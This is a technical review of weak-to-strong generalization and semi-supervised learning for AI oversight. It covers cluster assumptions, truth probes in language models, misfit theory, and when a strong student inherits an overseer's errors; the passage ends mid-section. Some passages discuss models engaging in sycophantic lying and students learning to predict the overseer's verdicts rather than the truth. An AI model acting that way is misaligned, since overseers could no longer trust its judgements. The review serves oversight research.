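A learner can choose the wrong gap even when the cluster assumption holds perfectly. Suppose equal numbers of proofs lie in three groups on a line, spread evenly from 0 to 1 (group A), 5 to 6 (group B) and 7 to 8 (group C). All the proofs in A and B are sound, and all those in C are unsound. No group mixes the two labels, so the cluster assumption holds. The true boundary runs through the empty region between B and C, so low-density separation holds too.

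A rule that cuts at the widest gap puts the boundary at 3, between A and B. The labels can then only determine whether each side is called sound or unsound. Every proof on the left is sound, but only half of those on the right are, so either name for the right side mislabels a third of all the proofs. More unlabelled proofs locate the edges of the gap more precisely but leave the error at a third.

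A learner that ignored the unlabelled proofs could do better. With one correct label from the middle of each group, it could put the boundary halfway between the last sound proof and the first unsound one, at 6.5, and make no mistakes. Ten correct labels on randomly chosen proofs have about a 95% chance of including all three groups. A vote within each group would also be right if every group had a correct label. The mistake is to assume that the classes differ at the widest gap, which is a much stronger assumption than that they differ at some gap. For example, if A holds geometry proofs while B and C hold algebra proofs, the widest gap separates the two subjects.

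This can happen even when the gaps contain some data. *Learning Low-Density Separators* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any continuous density with a single lowest point, the middle of the widest gap in a sample converges to that point as the sample grows. If a few proofs were scattered through both gaps and were sparsest at a point between A and B, more data would make the rule more certain to cut there.

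Even with only two groups, the sparsest point can be the wrong place to cut. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, a bell curve centred at 0 and one twice as wide centred at 4. The best threshold mislabels about 8.5% of cases, and one at the sparsest point between the centres mislabels about 10.7%. (They print 0.17 and 0.21, which match the sums of the two classes' error rates.) In another example, cutting at the sparsest point doubles the error. In a third, two bell curves of equal width overlap so much that they form a single hump, and the best boundary runs through the densest point.

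Similar failures occur when a learner fits the wrong statistical model. This is the classic way for unlabelled data to reduce accuracy, a problem for which Mey and Loog cite Cozman and Cohen (2006). Suppose a learner models the three groups of proofs as two bell curves of equal width, one for each class. Given many correct labels and no unlabelled proofs, it would put the boundary at about 5.9 and mislabel roughly 3% of the proofs. If it also had so many unlabelled proofs that they dominated the fit, it would put one curve over A and the other over B and C, because this matches the positions of the points much better. It would then mislabel a third of the proofs. The extra proofs would have helped if the model had been correct.

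### Which way causation runs

Schölkopf and colleagues (2012; also summarised by Mey and Loog) suggest a way to judge in advance whether inputs carry information about labels. They assume that the distribution of a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. If the input causes the label, then p(x) describes the cause and p(y|x) describes the mechanism, so learning more about the inputs gives no information about how they determine labels. Seeger's argument concerns this case. If the label causes the input, as in Castelli and Cover's model, p(x) is a mixture of the effects of different labels, so its shape may give information about the labels.

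An illness causes its symptoms, so patients' symptoms may fall into clusters that correspond to illnesses. Smoking and diet are causes of illness, and people may cluster by these habits without the clusters matching who falls ill. A method by von Kügelgen and colleagues (2019) therefore uses unlabelled data only for features that are effects of the label.

It is unclear which case a proof belongs to. Its text determines whether it is sound, and the mathematician reads the text before marking it, so both the true label and the weak label seem to be effects of the input. If so, unmarked proofs should not help. But the text also has causes. An author who understands an argument tends to write differently from one who is bluffing, and this could produce clusters that correlate with soundness. Pretraining may provide another link, because the student's representation of a proof depends on what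 it learned from a great deal of text in which people discuss which arguments work.

Training can also link the inputs to the overseer's verdicts. If developers have trained a model to satisfy the mathematician, the mathematician's standards influence which proofs it writes. Something similar happened with the programs in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. The distribution of the model's proofs therefore carries information about what the mathematician accepts. A student that learned from many more of these proofs might get better at predicting the mathematician's verdicts without getting better at recognising sound proofs.

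### No guarantee of improvement

Unlabelled data can do harm, and Krijthe and Loog (2018) showed that for a broad family of classifiers, no method of using it is guaranteed to do at least as well as using the labels alone. According to Mey and Loog, the result covers classifiers that model the labels directly, without modelling the inputs, and whose training loss falls steadily as a point moves further onto the correct side of the boundary. Under mild conditions, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled points for which the semi-supervised classifier does worse on them than the supervised one.

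Where the two classifiers disagree, the positions of the points can't rule out that the supervised one is right. The same reasoning suggests that no method that lets a student model's groupings overrule its overseer is guaranteed to do at least as well as copying the overseer's labels. Consistent with this, the confidence term in the GPT-4 experiments slightly hurt small students.

Developers can adjust how much the groupings count. Azizyan and colleagues (2013, described by Mey and Loog) do this by changing how distance is measured. They define the length of a path as the integral of e^(−αp) along it, where p is a smoothed density of the inputs, and the distance between two points as the length of the shortest path between them. When α is 0, this is ordinary straight-line distance and the method is purely supervised. A larger α shortens paths through dense regions, so points in the same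 cluster count as closer together. They choose α by cross-validation, holding back some of the labels and checking which value gives the best predictions of them.

*Random Matrix Analysis to Balance between Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (Feofanov, Tiomoko and Virmaux, 2023) studies a linear classifier with one weight for fitting the labels and another for pushing the boundary away from unlabelled points. At one extreme the classifier is an ordinary supervised method, and at the other it is a form of clustering. Choosing the weights by cross-validation can be unreliable when labels are scarce, so the paper derives a formula for the expected error at each setting when there are many examples and many dimensions, and uses it to choose them. On several benchmarks, this worked better than cross-validation and ran faster.

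Both procedures treat the available labels as correct. If the labels were the mathematician's marks, cross-validation would favour whichever setting best predicted the marks, including any consistent mistakes. A student whose groupings corrected those mistakes would score worse on the held-back marks, and we would need trusted labels to see that it was better.

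## Do the distinctions overseers care about form separate groups inside language models?

A student's groupings can help the mathematician only if its representation arranges sound and unsound proofs in a useful way. Researchers often say that a model represents a concept such as truth, but this can mean three things. A linear probe may be able to read the concept off the representation. The concept may lie along a main direction, one in which the points vary a great deal. Or its cases may form clusters with a sparse region between them. The cluster assumption requires the third, but most of the evidence is of the first kind, from probes.

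### Readable without a gap

Suppose the points for 1,000 proofs are spread evenly over a rectangle 10 units long and 2 units wide, and the proofs in the upper half of its width are sound. A probe that reads the width coordinate would classify every proof correctly. But the width accounts for only about 4% of the variance, and there is no gap between the sound and unsound proofs. An algorithm that divided the points into two compact groups would split the rectangle into two halves, each 5 units long, and half of the proofs in each group would be sound. If soundness depended on position along the length instead, it would follow the direction of greatest variance, but there would still be no gap.

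Probes for real concepts usually make some mistakes, and the number of mistakes limits how large a gap there can be. Researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table assumes equal numbers of true and false statements, whose scores follow two bell curves of the same width:

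| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Accuracy of the best threshold | AUROC | Density midway between the centres, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 64% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 | 27% |

On these assumptions, there is no sparse region at all along the probe's direction until the AUROC exceeds 0.92.

Distances between statements may not reveal a gap between groups even where one exists. Suppose true and false statements differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 400 independent coordinates. When a probe adds up all the coordinates, the centres of the two groups are 4 standard deviations apart, so the probe classifies 98% of statements correctly. But two statements with the same label are typically 28.3 apart and two with different labels 28.6, while individual distances vary by about 1 either way, so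 a statement's nearest neighbours would be little help in predicting its label.

### True and false statements

The best-known early evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and found a direction that separated the true ones from the false ones across topics and sentence structures. However, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) point out in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that Marks and Tegmark examined only particular layers and only factual statements.

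The direction seems to come from pretraining. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. On new statements, all four reached an AUROC of 1.0 when Llama-3.1-8B had its trained weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when those were replaced with random ones.

Negation is a harder test. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But a probe can beat chance and still make many errors, and the researchers tested each model at a single layer.

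The choice of layer matters a good deal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative statements was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, because it had learned a direction that depends on whether the sentence contains "not". By the middle layers, a direction that works for both kinds of sentence was stronger. The two were about equally strong at layer 12, the layer where Bao and colleagues tested the base version of the model. Some of the failures they attribute to weaker models may therefore come from probing too early a layer.

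Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple statements worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics. The same probes did better than chance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself. In a more practical test, the team sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each trivia question. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 64.1% of those the probe accepted. The probe accepted about 80% of all the answers, so these figures imply that it accepted 93% of the correct ones but also 65% of the wrong ones.

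There may also be more than one truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but scored about 0.55, close to chance, on what the researchers call sycophantic lying, where the model answered a science question and then switched to a different answer because a user who claimed to have a PhD favoured it. (An expert's opinion is also evidence, so some of these switches may not have been lies.) A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, although training on a single kind of data did not find it.

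In the mathematician's case, a probe trained on trusted labels for textbook facts might therefore work on many other facts but fail when the student defers to the mathematician.

### Statements that take several steps to check

Judging a proof takes more than recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues made their statements gradually harder while relying on the same knowledge about cities. The simplest gave a city's country. A harder one was that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

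For single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, true and false statements formed clearly separate clusters at layer 25. For the five-city lists, a probe trained on the same task had an AUROC of 0.82, but in a plot, the two groups were almost completely mixed. This is consistent with the bell-curve table, where an AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to centres only 1.3 standard deviations apart, too close to leave a gap between the groups. A probe trained on two-city lists, which the model can check without really counting, scored only 0.57 on five-city lists.

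Arithmetic followed the same pattern. Correct and incorrect equations with one operation were separable, but those with two or three became increasingly mixed.

The plots favored showing clusters, because one axis was the probe's direction, which the researchers had found using correct labels. An algorithm without labels would have to find that direction among thousands of others. On the other hand, the harder statements were also longer, the probes read only the last token, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters. A more capable model might separate statements that these models could not, because it might have worked out the answer by the last token. But the results give little reason to expect a clear gap between sound and unsound proofs at the limit of what a model can check.

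Prompt wording matters too. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original one. Asking the question also helped some probes work on tasks they weren't trained on. For example, the average score of a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic rose from 0.96 to 1.0 on the three simplest factual tasks.

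### Groups by wording, topic and format

The most obvious groups in a representation are often unrelated to truth. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measured what share of a token's nearest neighbours were the same word. The share was nearly 1 in the early and middle layers. In the last layers it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for varied text, still far above chance. Researchers who represent each proof by its last token may therefore find groups of proofs that end in the same word or symbol. Poulis and colleagues avoided this by ending every plain statement with a full stop.

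Training to predict the next token encourages a model to group text by what is likely to follow it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that phrases such as "want to" lie near the infinitive verbs that can follow them. Two proofs with similar likely continuations may therefore be close together even if only one is sound.

One remedy is to find these groups and cancel their effect. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, did this for contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method that random words such as "Banana" and "Shed" had misled. Their procedure has four steps:

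1. Average the representations of the two versions of each question, such as the one ending in "positive" and the one ending in "negative". The average keeps what the versions share, including the random word, and should lose the difference between the true version and the false one.
2. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.
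3. Normalize the representations within each cluster, instead of across the whole dataset as CCS usually does.
4. Train the probe as usual.

Suppose that in one coordinate the "positive" version averages 4 higher than the "negative" one when the text ends in "Banana", and 4 lower when it ends in "Shed". The review's real sentiment shifts this difference by only 1 in either direction. The average difference across the whole dataset is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing, and a probe will most easily separate "Banana" from "Shed". Subtracting each cluster's own average removes the difference of 4 due to the final word and leaves the shift of 1 due to sentiment.

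With random words, the method raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, and that of PCA, which is simpler than CCS, from 51% to 81%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 94%. When the prompt contained the opinion of the fictional expert Alice, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA gained only one percentage point.

Laurito and colleagues also found that distracting features misled CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Alice's stated opinion misled only a few of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B. They could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of three models, and CCS did well in that experiment even without their method. How easily a planted feature misleads a probe seems to depend a good deal on the model.

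Cluster normalization treats clusters as a nuisance, whereas the cluster assumption treats them as a guide to the labels. The normalization is safe only if the average of a pair contains no information about which version is true. It also does not remove a rival concept of truth. On questions about common misconceptions, the simpler method scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with an instruction to read claims literally, with or without the new normalization. For the same reason, the normalization would not remove "the mathematician would accept this", which changes between the two versions of a question just as soundness does.

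### Concepts that come in degrees

Helpfulness and harmfulness are matters of degree, so there may be no natural gap between "helpful" and "unhelpful" responses. If responses vary smoothly in quality, the overseer's threshold is partly a convention and cannot be inferred from the positions of unlabelled responses.

Developers often avoid thresholds by asking which of two responses is better, but this puts the boundary in the densest region. If quality follows a bell curve, the difference in quality between two randomly chosen responses also follows a bell curve, centred on zero, where the right answer changes from "the first" to "the second". More than a quarter of pairs differ by less than half a standard deviation of quality. The difference between two independent draws is densest at zero for any smooth distribution of quality, including one with two clusters. Low-density separation therefore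 fails along the quality axis unless developers leave out the close pairs, which are often the ones where overseers most need help.

Many datasets leave out borderline cases. Ying and colleagues removed ambiguous statements, and their ethical examples describe behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong. Their probes were nearly perfect on these examples, but a model may not separate borderline cases equally well.

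Even when categories are distinct, the groups in a model's representation may differ from the ones people would name. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that single neurons' activations for different news topics followed overlapping bell curves, with less overlap in the neurons most relevant to the topic. A dense region in a representation is also not necessarily a category of content. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that models' metaphors about time form two clusters, and every clustering method it tried chose more than two. When a language model sorted the metaphors by what they compared time to, one comparison dominated and many others were rare.

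### How pretraining could create usable structure

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used a very small network to test a version of Burns's idea that models track truth because true statements tend to occur together. Each training example contained two statements, such as one giving a country's capital and one giving a person's nationality. Either both were correct or both had random endings.

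The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but true and false examples became linearly separable only after about 7,500. In a simplified version of the network, this separation arises because an ending that matches the memorised one partly cancels it, leaving a shorter vector than a mismatch does. A later step scales all vectors to the same length, which turns this difference in length into a difference in direction that a probe can read. The separation helps the network predict the second fact with more confidence when the first was true.

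Llama-3-8B's behavior was consistent with this account. After two false sentences, it assigned the correct ending of the next sentence a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility among several. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker, because it comes from events that news articles describe as not having happened, and those descriptions can be true. In their model, "true" also means whatever the training text usually says, so an argument with a gap that mathematicians routinely overlook could count as sound.

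Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask whether weak labels can make use of such structure. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model the concept as a single direction in the space of inputs, and pretraining as finding the direction of greatest variance. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give each task its own *subspace*, a smaller set of directions that contains the one the task depends on. Much of what makes training succeed is an assumption in both:

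| | Yao and colleagues | Awano and Suzuki |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed about pretraining | The direction of greatest variance is already close to the target | The student's neurons are already grouped by task and start almost entirely within the right subspaces |
| Assumed about the supervisor | Its bias is small enough for the true signal to dominate | Its neurons already point almost exactly along the target direction |
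| Assumed about the inputs | They form one bell-shaped cloud, stretched in one direction | Nearly all of them lie in the target task's subspace |
| Proved | The student stays near the target, with a remaining error that depends partly on the supervisor's bias | The student finds the target direction and keeps the directions for other tasks |

Neither result relies on a gap between classes. A student can therefore benefit from its pretraining without clusters, as long as the right direction is prominent or it already has the right subspace.

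The theorems provide less evidence about correcting an overseer. In Yao and colleagues' theory, the student starts near the target, so even before it sees any weak labels, it may be closer to the target than the supervisor is. The labels then mainly determine which end of the direction means "yes". In Awano and Suzuki's guarantee, the weak model's error limits how close the student gets to the target direction. In their account, the student surpasses the weak model by learning the task while keeping its other abilities, not by correcting the weak model's mistakes.

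Yao and colleagues also tested real models at many stages of pretraining: 154 for Pythia-6.9B and 317 for OLMo-7B. Models with about a billion parameters supplied weak labels for which responses were more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest stages did worse than their supervisors, but later students did better, and accuracy then levelled off. Over the first 50 stages, the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels explained 44% to 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and task. The model's loss on ordinary text explained 26% to 45%.

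The experiment's design partly guarantees this link. Yao and colleagues describe the students as linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, so the students can only use what a linear probe could read. The experiment supports the idea that weak labels work better once pretraining has made a concept readable, but it did not test whether the concept formed clusters.

### Whether fine-tuning preserves it

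Training on the overseer's labels also changes the representation. Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels made the intended concept easier for a probe to read. Awano and Suzuki prove that training can also do damage in their model, where ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels pulls neurons for related tasks towards the target direction and erases what they had learned. Their weak-to-strong method avoids this loss.

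A simulation with 1,024 dimensions and two related tasks confirmed both effects. Neurons for the second task kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction when the model trained on weak labels, but drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the first task's direction under ordinary fine-tuning. But the two methods differ in more than the source of the labels. The weak-to-strong student trains almost entirely on inputs from the target subspace and on a transformed version of the weak model's output, while the ordinary one trains on inputs from the whole space. The advantage does not come from the labels being weak, so a developer who simply fine-tuned a model on the mathematician's marks could not count on it.

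Ying and colleagues compared base models with the chat versions that developers had trained further. Probes trained on four kinds of factual and logical statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in their respective chat versions. The comparison cannot show which part of the further training caused the drop, but it suggests that a developer who wants to use the structure from pretraining should check for it again after each round of training, and perhaps look for it in the base model first.

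## Which of the overseer's errors does the student inherit?

A vote within clusters is a poor model of training if soundness is a direction in the student's representation, with no gap between sound and unsound proofs. Another group of theories therefore describes the overseer's mistakes as directions too. In these theories, whether the student inherits a pattern of mistakes depends on whether it could reproduce that pattern from its own representation.

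### Errors the student can and cannot express

Suppose the mathematician gives each of 1,000 proofs a score instead of a simple mark. We can treat these scores as the coordinates of one point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The true scores are another point, and the overseer's error is the arrow from that point to the mathematician's.

The student scores a proof by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation, and training adjusts only the weights. Different weights produce different lists of scores, but if the representation has far fewer than 1,000 numbers, most lists are out of reach. The lists within reach form a flat subspace, V. With squared loss, training picks the point in V closest to the mathematician's scores, which is their *projection* onto V. If the true scores lie in V, then:

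projection of (true scores + error) = true scores + the part of the error inside V

The student inherits the part of the overseer's error that it can express and filters out the part perpendicular to V. For example, the mathematician may give extra points for polished prose and mark more harshly late in the day. The student sees the text but not when it was marked, so it can learn to favor polished prose but can't learn the late-day harshness.

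Clusters are a special case in which the student must give every proof in a cluster the same score. The projection is then the average of the mathematician's scores for that cluster. Suppose the true score of a sound proof is 1, and in a cluster of sound proofs the mathematician scores 30% as 0 and the rest as 1. The student then gives every proof 0.7. It inherits an error of 0.3 on each proof, but rounding to the nearest whole number still gives the correct score.

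### The misfit identity

Let t be the true scores, w the overseer's scores and s the student's. The overseer's error splits into two steps:

w − t = (w − s) + (s − t)

The first step is perpendicular to V, because s is the projection of w. The second lies inside V. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths add up:

‖w − t‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − t‖²

Dividing by the number of proofs turns these into mean squared errors. The middle term is the *misfit*, the student's remaining error on the weak labels. The student's error is therefore lower than the overseer's by exactly the misfit.

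Suppose the mathematician's two habits are unrelated, and that one adds 4 to the mean squared error and the other adds 1:

| | Late marking adds 4, polish adds 1 | Late marking adds 1, polish adds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's error | 5 | 5 |
| Misfit (late marking, filtered out) | 4 | 1 |
| Student's error (polish, inherited) | 1 | 4 |

The overseer is equally inaccurate in both cases, but the student removes 80% of the error in one and 20% in the other.

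Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version in which V can be any convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A small step from s towards t then stays inside V, so it cannot bring the student closer to w. The angle at s between w and t is therefore at least a right angle, so the improvement is at least the misfit.

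The result is attractive because developers can measure the misfit without correct labels. But the misfit gives only the size of the improvement, so they also need the overseer's error to know how much error remains.

The assumption that the student can express the truth is a more serious problem. Suppose the true scores have a part outside V with mean square u, unrelated to the overseer's mistakes. The student misses this part even when the overseer gets it right. If F is the error the student filters out, the misfit becomes F + u, while the improvement becomes F − u. A misfit of 4 could mean that the student's error is 4 lower than the overseer's or 4 higher, and the weak labels alone can't distinguish these cases.

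In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on artificial tasks, the improvement matched the misfit almost exactly. When they swapped the two models, so that the one with the better representation supervised the other, the misfit instead matched the loss in accuracy. The roles also reversed when both models had little pretraining data, because the smaller network then learned the better representation.

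Another test of the result used the prediction of molecular properties, with a pretrained model called MolBERT as the student and eight much smaller models as supervisors. For each supervisor, the student's error was predicted by subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error. On one dataset, these predictions identified the best of the eight resulting students and ranked them correctly except for three swapped neighbouring pairs. Every predicted error was too low, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2, presumably in part because MolBERT could not express the target fully. The method also requires each supervisor's true error, so an overseer without correct labels cannot use it.

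Mulgund and Pabbaraju's *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the result to classifiers trained with cross-entropy. But a smaller loss does not always mean more correct answers. In the example of the ten clusters of 100, the overseer makes 51 mistakes in each of five clusters and 9 in each of the others. A student that gives each cluster its average label has a mean squared error of 0.134, compared with the overseer's 0.3, and the difference equals the misfit of 0.166. After rounding, the student is wrong on half of the cases and the overseer on only 30%.

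### Predicting the student's error from two representations

When the overseer is another model, researchers can inspect the representation that its errors come from. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this to work out which errors the student will inherit. Let y be the correct labels, P_w the projection onto what the supervisor can express, and P_s the projection onto what the student can express. The supervisor learns P_w·y and misses the rest, y − P_w·y. The student's shortfall, compared with training on correct labels, is the part of this that it could have learned:

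shortfall ≈ P_s(y − P_w·y)

Both projections use only the *principal* part of each representation, which consists of the directions prominent enough to estimate reliably from a sample. They also shrink the less prominent directions to account for regularization, which is anything in training that favors simpler solutions.

In one example, the correct scores y vary around zero with a variance of 1. The supervisor's only input is a mixture of y and unrelated noise z, with 60% of the variance from y. Its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49z, so its error is −0.4y + 0.49z and its mean squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student's representation contains y but not z, so the student filters out the noise but inherits the −0.4y, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.16.

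The student therefore predicts 0.6y. It underestimates how far each case is from the average but ranks every case correctly. If the task were to say whether y is above or below zero, the supervisor would be wrong about 22% of the time and the student would never be wrong. Squared error makes the student look worse than it is here, whereas with the clusters it made the student look better than it was.

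The student in this example also reproduces the supervisor's training labels almost exactly, including the mistakes. Besides y, its representation has very many faint, random coordinates, which it uses to memorise the noise in each training label. These coordinates are almost unrelated from one case to the next, so the memorised noise has little effect on new cases. This is called *benign overfitting*. Lang and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee for a student that copies every label, but such a student can still outperform its supervisor on new cases.

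To predict students' errors without labels, Xue and colleagues calculated the largest shortfall that any set of labels of a given size could produce. They fixed one student at a time and varied its supervisor:

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What training adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three properties of molecules | Final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | Two kinds of moral judgement | Final layer |
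| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

They report a strong rank correlation between this measure and the student's error in all three settings. Among Qwen-7B's smaller supervisors, the measure predicted the student's error well, while the size of the supervisor's representation predicted it poorly. The Qwen-7B result is the most encouraging because the theory covers only training on a fixed representation.

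The measure ranks supervisors for a given student but doesn't predict how large the student's error will be. Because it ignores the labels, it gives the same value on a set of proofs whether the task is to identify which are sound or which are about algebra. It can't be applied to the mathematician, because nobody can write down the mathematician's representation as a matrix.

### Why it helps if the two models differ

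A supervisor can have a good representation and still make mistakes because it learned from a small, noisy sample. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, calculated how much of this error a student inherits in linear regression. The supervisor learns from n noisy but otherwise correct labels and then labels N new cases for the student. The supervisor uses d_w directions, the student uses d_s, and d_o measures how many they share. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the errors that come from it are:

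supervisor: σ² · d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² · [d_o + (d_s / N) · (d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The student inherits the supervisor's error in full in the directions they share, however many weak labels it gets. The supervisor's errors in its other directions act like random noise in the student's training and average out as the number of weak labels, N, grows.

Dong and colleagues ran simulations with 200 directions for the supervisor and 100 for the student. According to the formula, with 1,000 weak labels and 10 shared directions, the student inherits (10 + 0.1 × 190) / 200, or about 15%, of the supervisor's error. With 90 shared directions it inherits about 51%. Unlimited weak labels would lower these figures only to 5% and 45%.

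Their example is identifying a car's make. A supervisor that relies on body shape will make mistakes about shapes. Those mistakes are unrelated to the badge on the bonnet, so a student that looks at the badge can't learn them. The co-training example of prose and formulas works in much the same way.

The simulations matched the formulas. When the student shared few directions with its supervisor, it could outperform both the supervisor and a copy of itself trained directly on the n original labels. When they shared many, it outperformed only the supervisor. The team found a similar pattern when models estimated people's ages from photographs. The student, a CLIP model, tended to recover more of the performance gap when it shared a smaller proportion of its supervisor's directions, and also when the researchers added noise to the original labels.

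A supervisor's noise averages out, but its bias, the error that would remain on average over many training samples, may not. The theorem guarantees only that the student's bias will exceed the supervisor's by no more than a small amount. In simulations with little noise, the student sometimes did worse than its supervisor. The mathematician's weakness for polished proofs is a bias, and a language model trained on mathematicians' writing probably shares many of their directions.

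### Cases that contain both an easy and a hard pattern

A student may also need to learn a pattern that its overseer can't see. Suppose some unsound proofs contain an algebra slip, which the mathematician usually notices, and others are circular in a way only the student could detect. If some proofs have both faults, the mathematician will usually reject them because of the slip, and the student can learn from those rejections that circular proofs are unsound. It can then reject circular proofs that contain no slip.

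Shin, Cooper and Sala call the share of such cases the *overlap density* in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. Suppose 50 proofs have both faults and the mathematician marks 45 of them correctly, while another 150 are only circular and the mathematician guesses. The first group gives the student 40 more correct marks than wrong ones. In the second group, the numbers of correct and wrong marks typically differ by about 12 in either direction. The surplus of 40 is much larger than that, so the student gets a clear signal. With only 5 overlapping proofs, the surplus would be about 4, and chance could easily hide it.

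But if the mathematician *accepts* 80% of the circular proofs without slips, the second group contains 90 more wrong marks than correct ones, which outweigh the 40. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the supervisor is wrong on at most half of the hard cases.

The procedure for finding overlapping cases has two steps:

1. Set aside the cases on which the supervisor has low confidence. These presumably contain only the hard pattern.
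2. For each remaining case, multiply its representation entry by entry with that of each case set aside and add up the products. A large total, positive or negative, suggests that the case contains the hard pattern too.

An algorithm sets both thresholds by looking for an abrupt change in the scores. The first step works only if the supervisor is less confident when it is guessing. A mathematician who confidently accepts circular proofs would leave those proofs among the cases that seem easy.

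Shin and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B on 19 language datasets, and simple labelling rules to supervise a small network on nine others. They varied the share of overlapping cases in the training data from 0 to 100%. Students generally became more accurate as the share rose, but how much they improved depended on the dataset. Where the procedure found few overlapping cases or identified them poorly, students did worse than their supervisors. In the middle range, they did about as well or slightly better, and in the best cases they came close to students trained on correct labels.

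Some of this improvement may come from cleaner labels, because the procedure selects cases where the supervisor is confident. A simulation with known patterns provides better evidence for the mechanism. As the team added overlapping cases, accuracy rose most on cases with only the hard pattern, where the supervisor was guessing. The researchers also built an algorithm that samples from several data sources and increasingly favours the one with the most overlap. On some datasets, it produced better students than random sampling.

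### Whether a more capable student inherits more

A more capable student can express more of the truth but also more of the overseer's mistakes. Suppose each proof carries a time stamp, and a more capable student uses it to learn that the overseer marks more harshly late in the day. In the example where late marking added 4 to the overseer's error and polish added 1, the misfit falls from 4 to 0, and the student's error rises from 1 to 5. Greater ability helps only if expressing more of the truth reduces the student's error by more than copying the overseer's mistakes increases it.

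In the GPT-4 experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, argues that this cannot continue indefinitely. It compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos and so learns the corrected text, but one who could model the typesetter well enough would learn the typos too. The post concludes that a very strong student with a very weak teacher and enough labels will end up imitating the teacher.

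The argument allows for a wide intermediate range, because a student has to be much stronger than its teacher to imitate it exactly, just as a computer needs far more processing power than an old games console to emulate it. But imitation is easier if the teacher's outputs were in the student's pretraining data, as human judgements usually are.

Suppose an ideal reasoner starts out 1,000 times more confident that the marks reflect soundness, with a 10% rate of random error, than that they reflect the mathematician's habits, which it can predict perfectly. If the habits determine the marks, each mark favours the habits explanation by a factor of about 1.4 on average. After about 21 marks, the reasoner would consider the two explanations equally likely, and further marks would lead it to switch to the habits explanation.

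The post suggests treating each weak label as weaker evidence than a true observation and limiting the labels' total weight. If 1,000 marks together counted for only ten, the reasoner would still favour soundness by about 39 to 1, but it would also learn much less about soundness from them. The author says the formal details are unfinished.

Regularization and early stopping offer a more practical reply, because a student that *can* express a mistake may not learn it in the time available. When gradient descent, the standard training method, fits a linear student with squared loss, the share it has learned along a direction of variance λ after time t is approximately:

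1 − e^(−λt)

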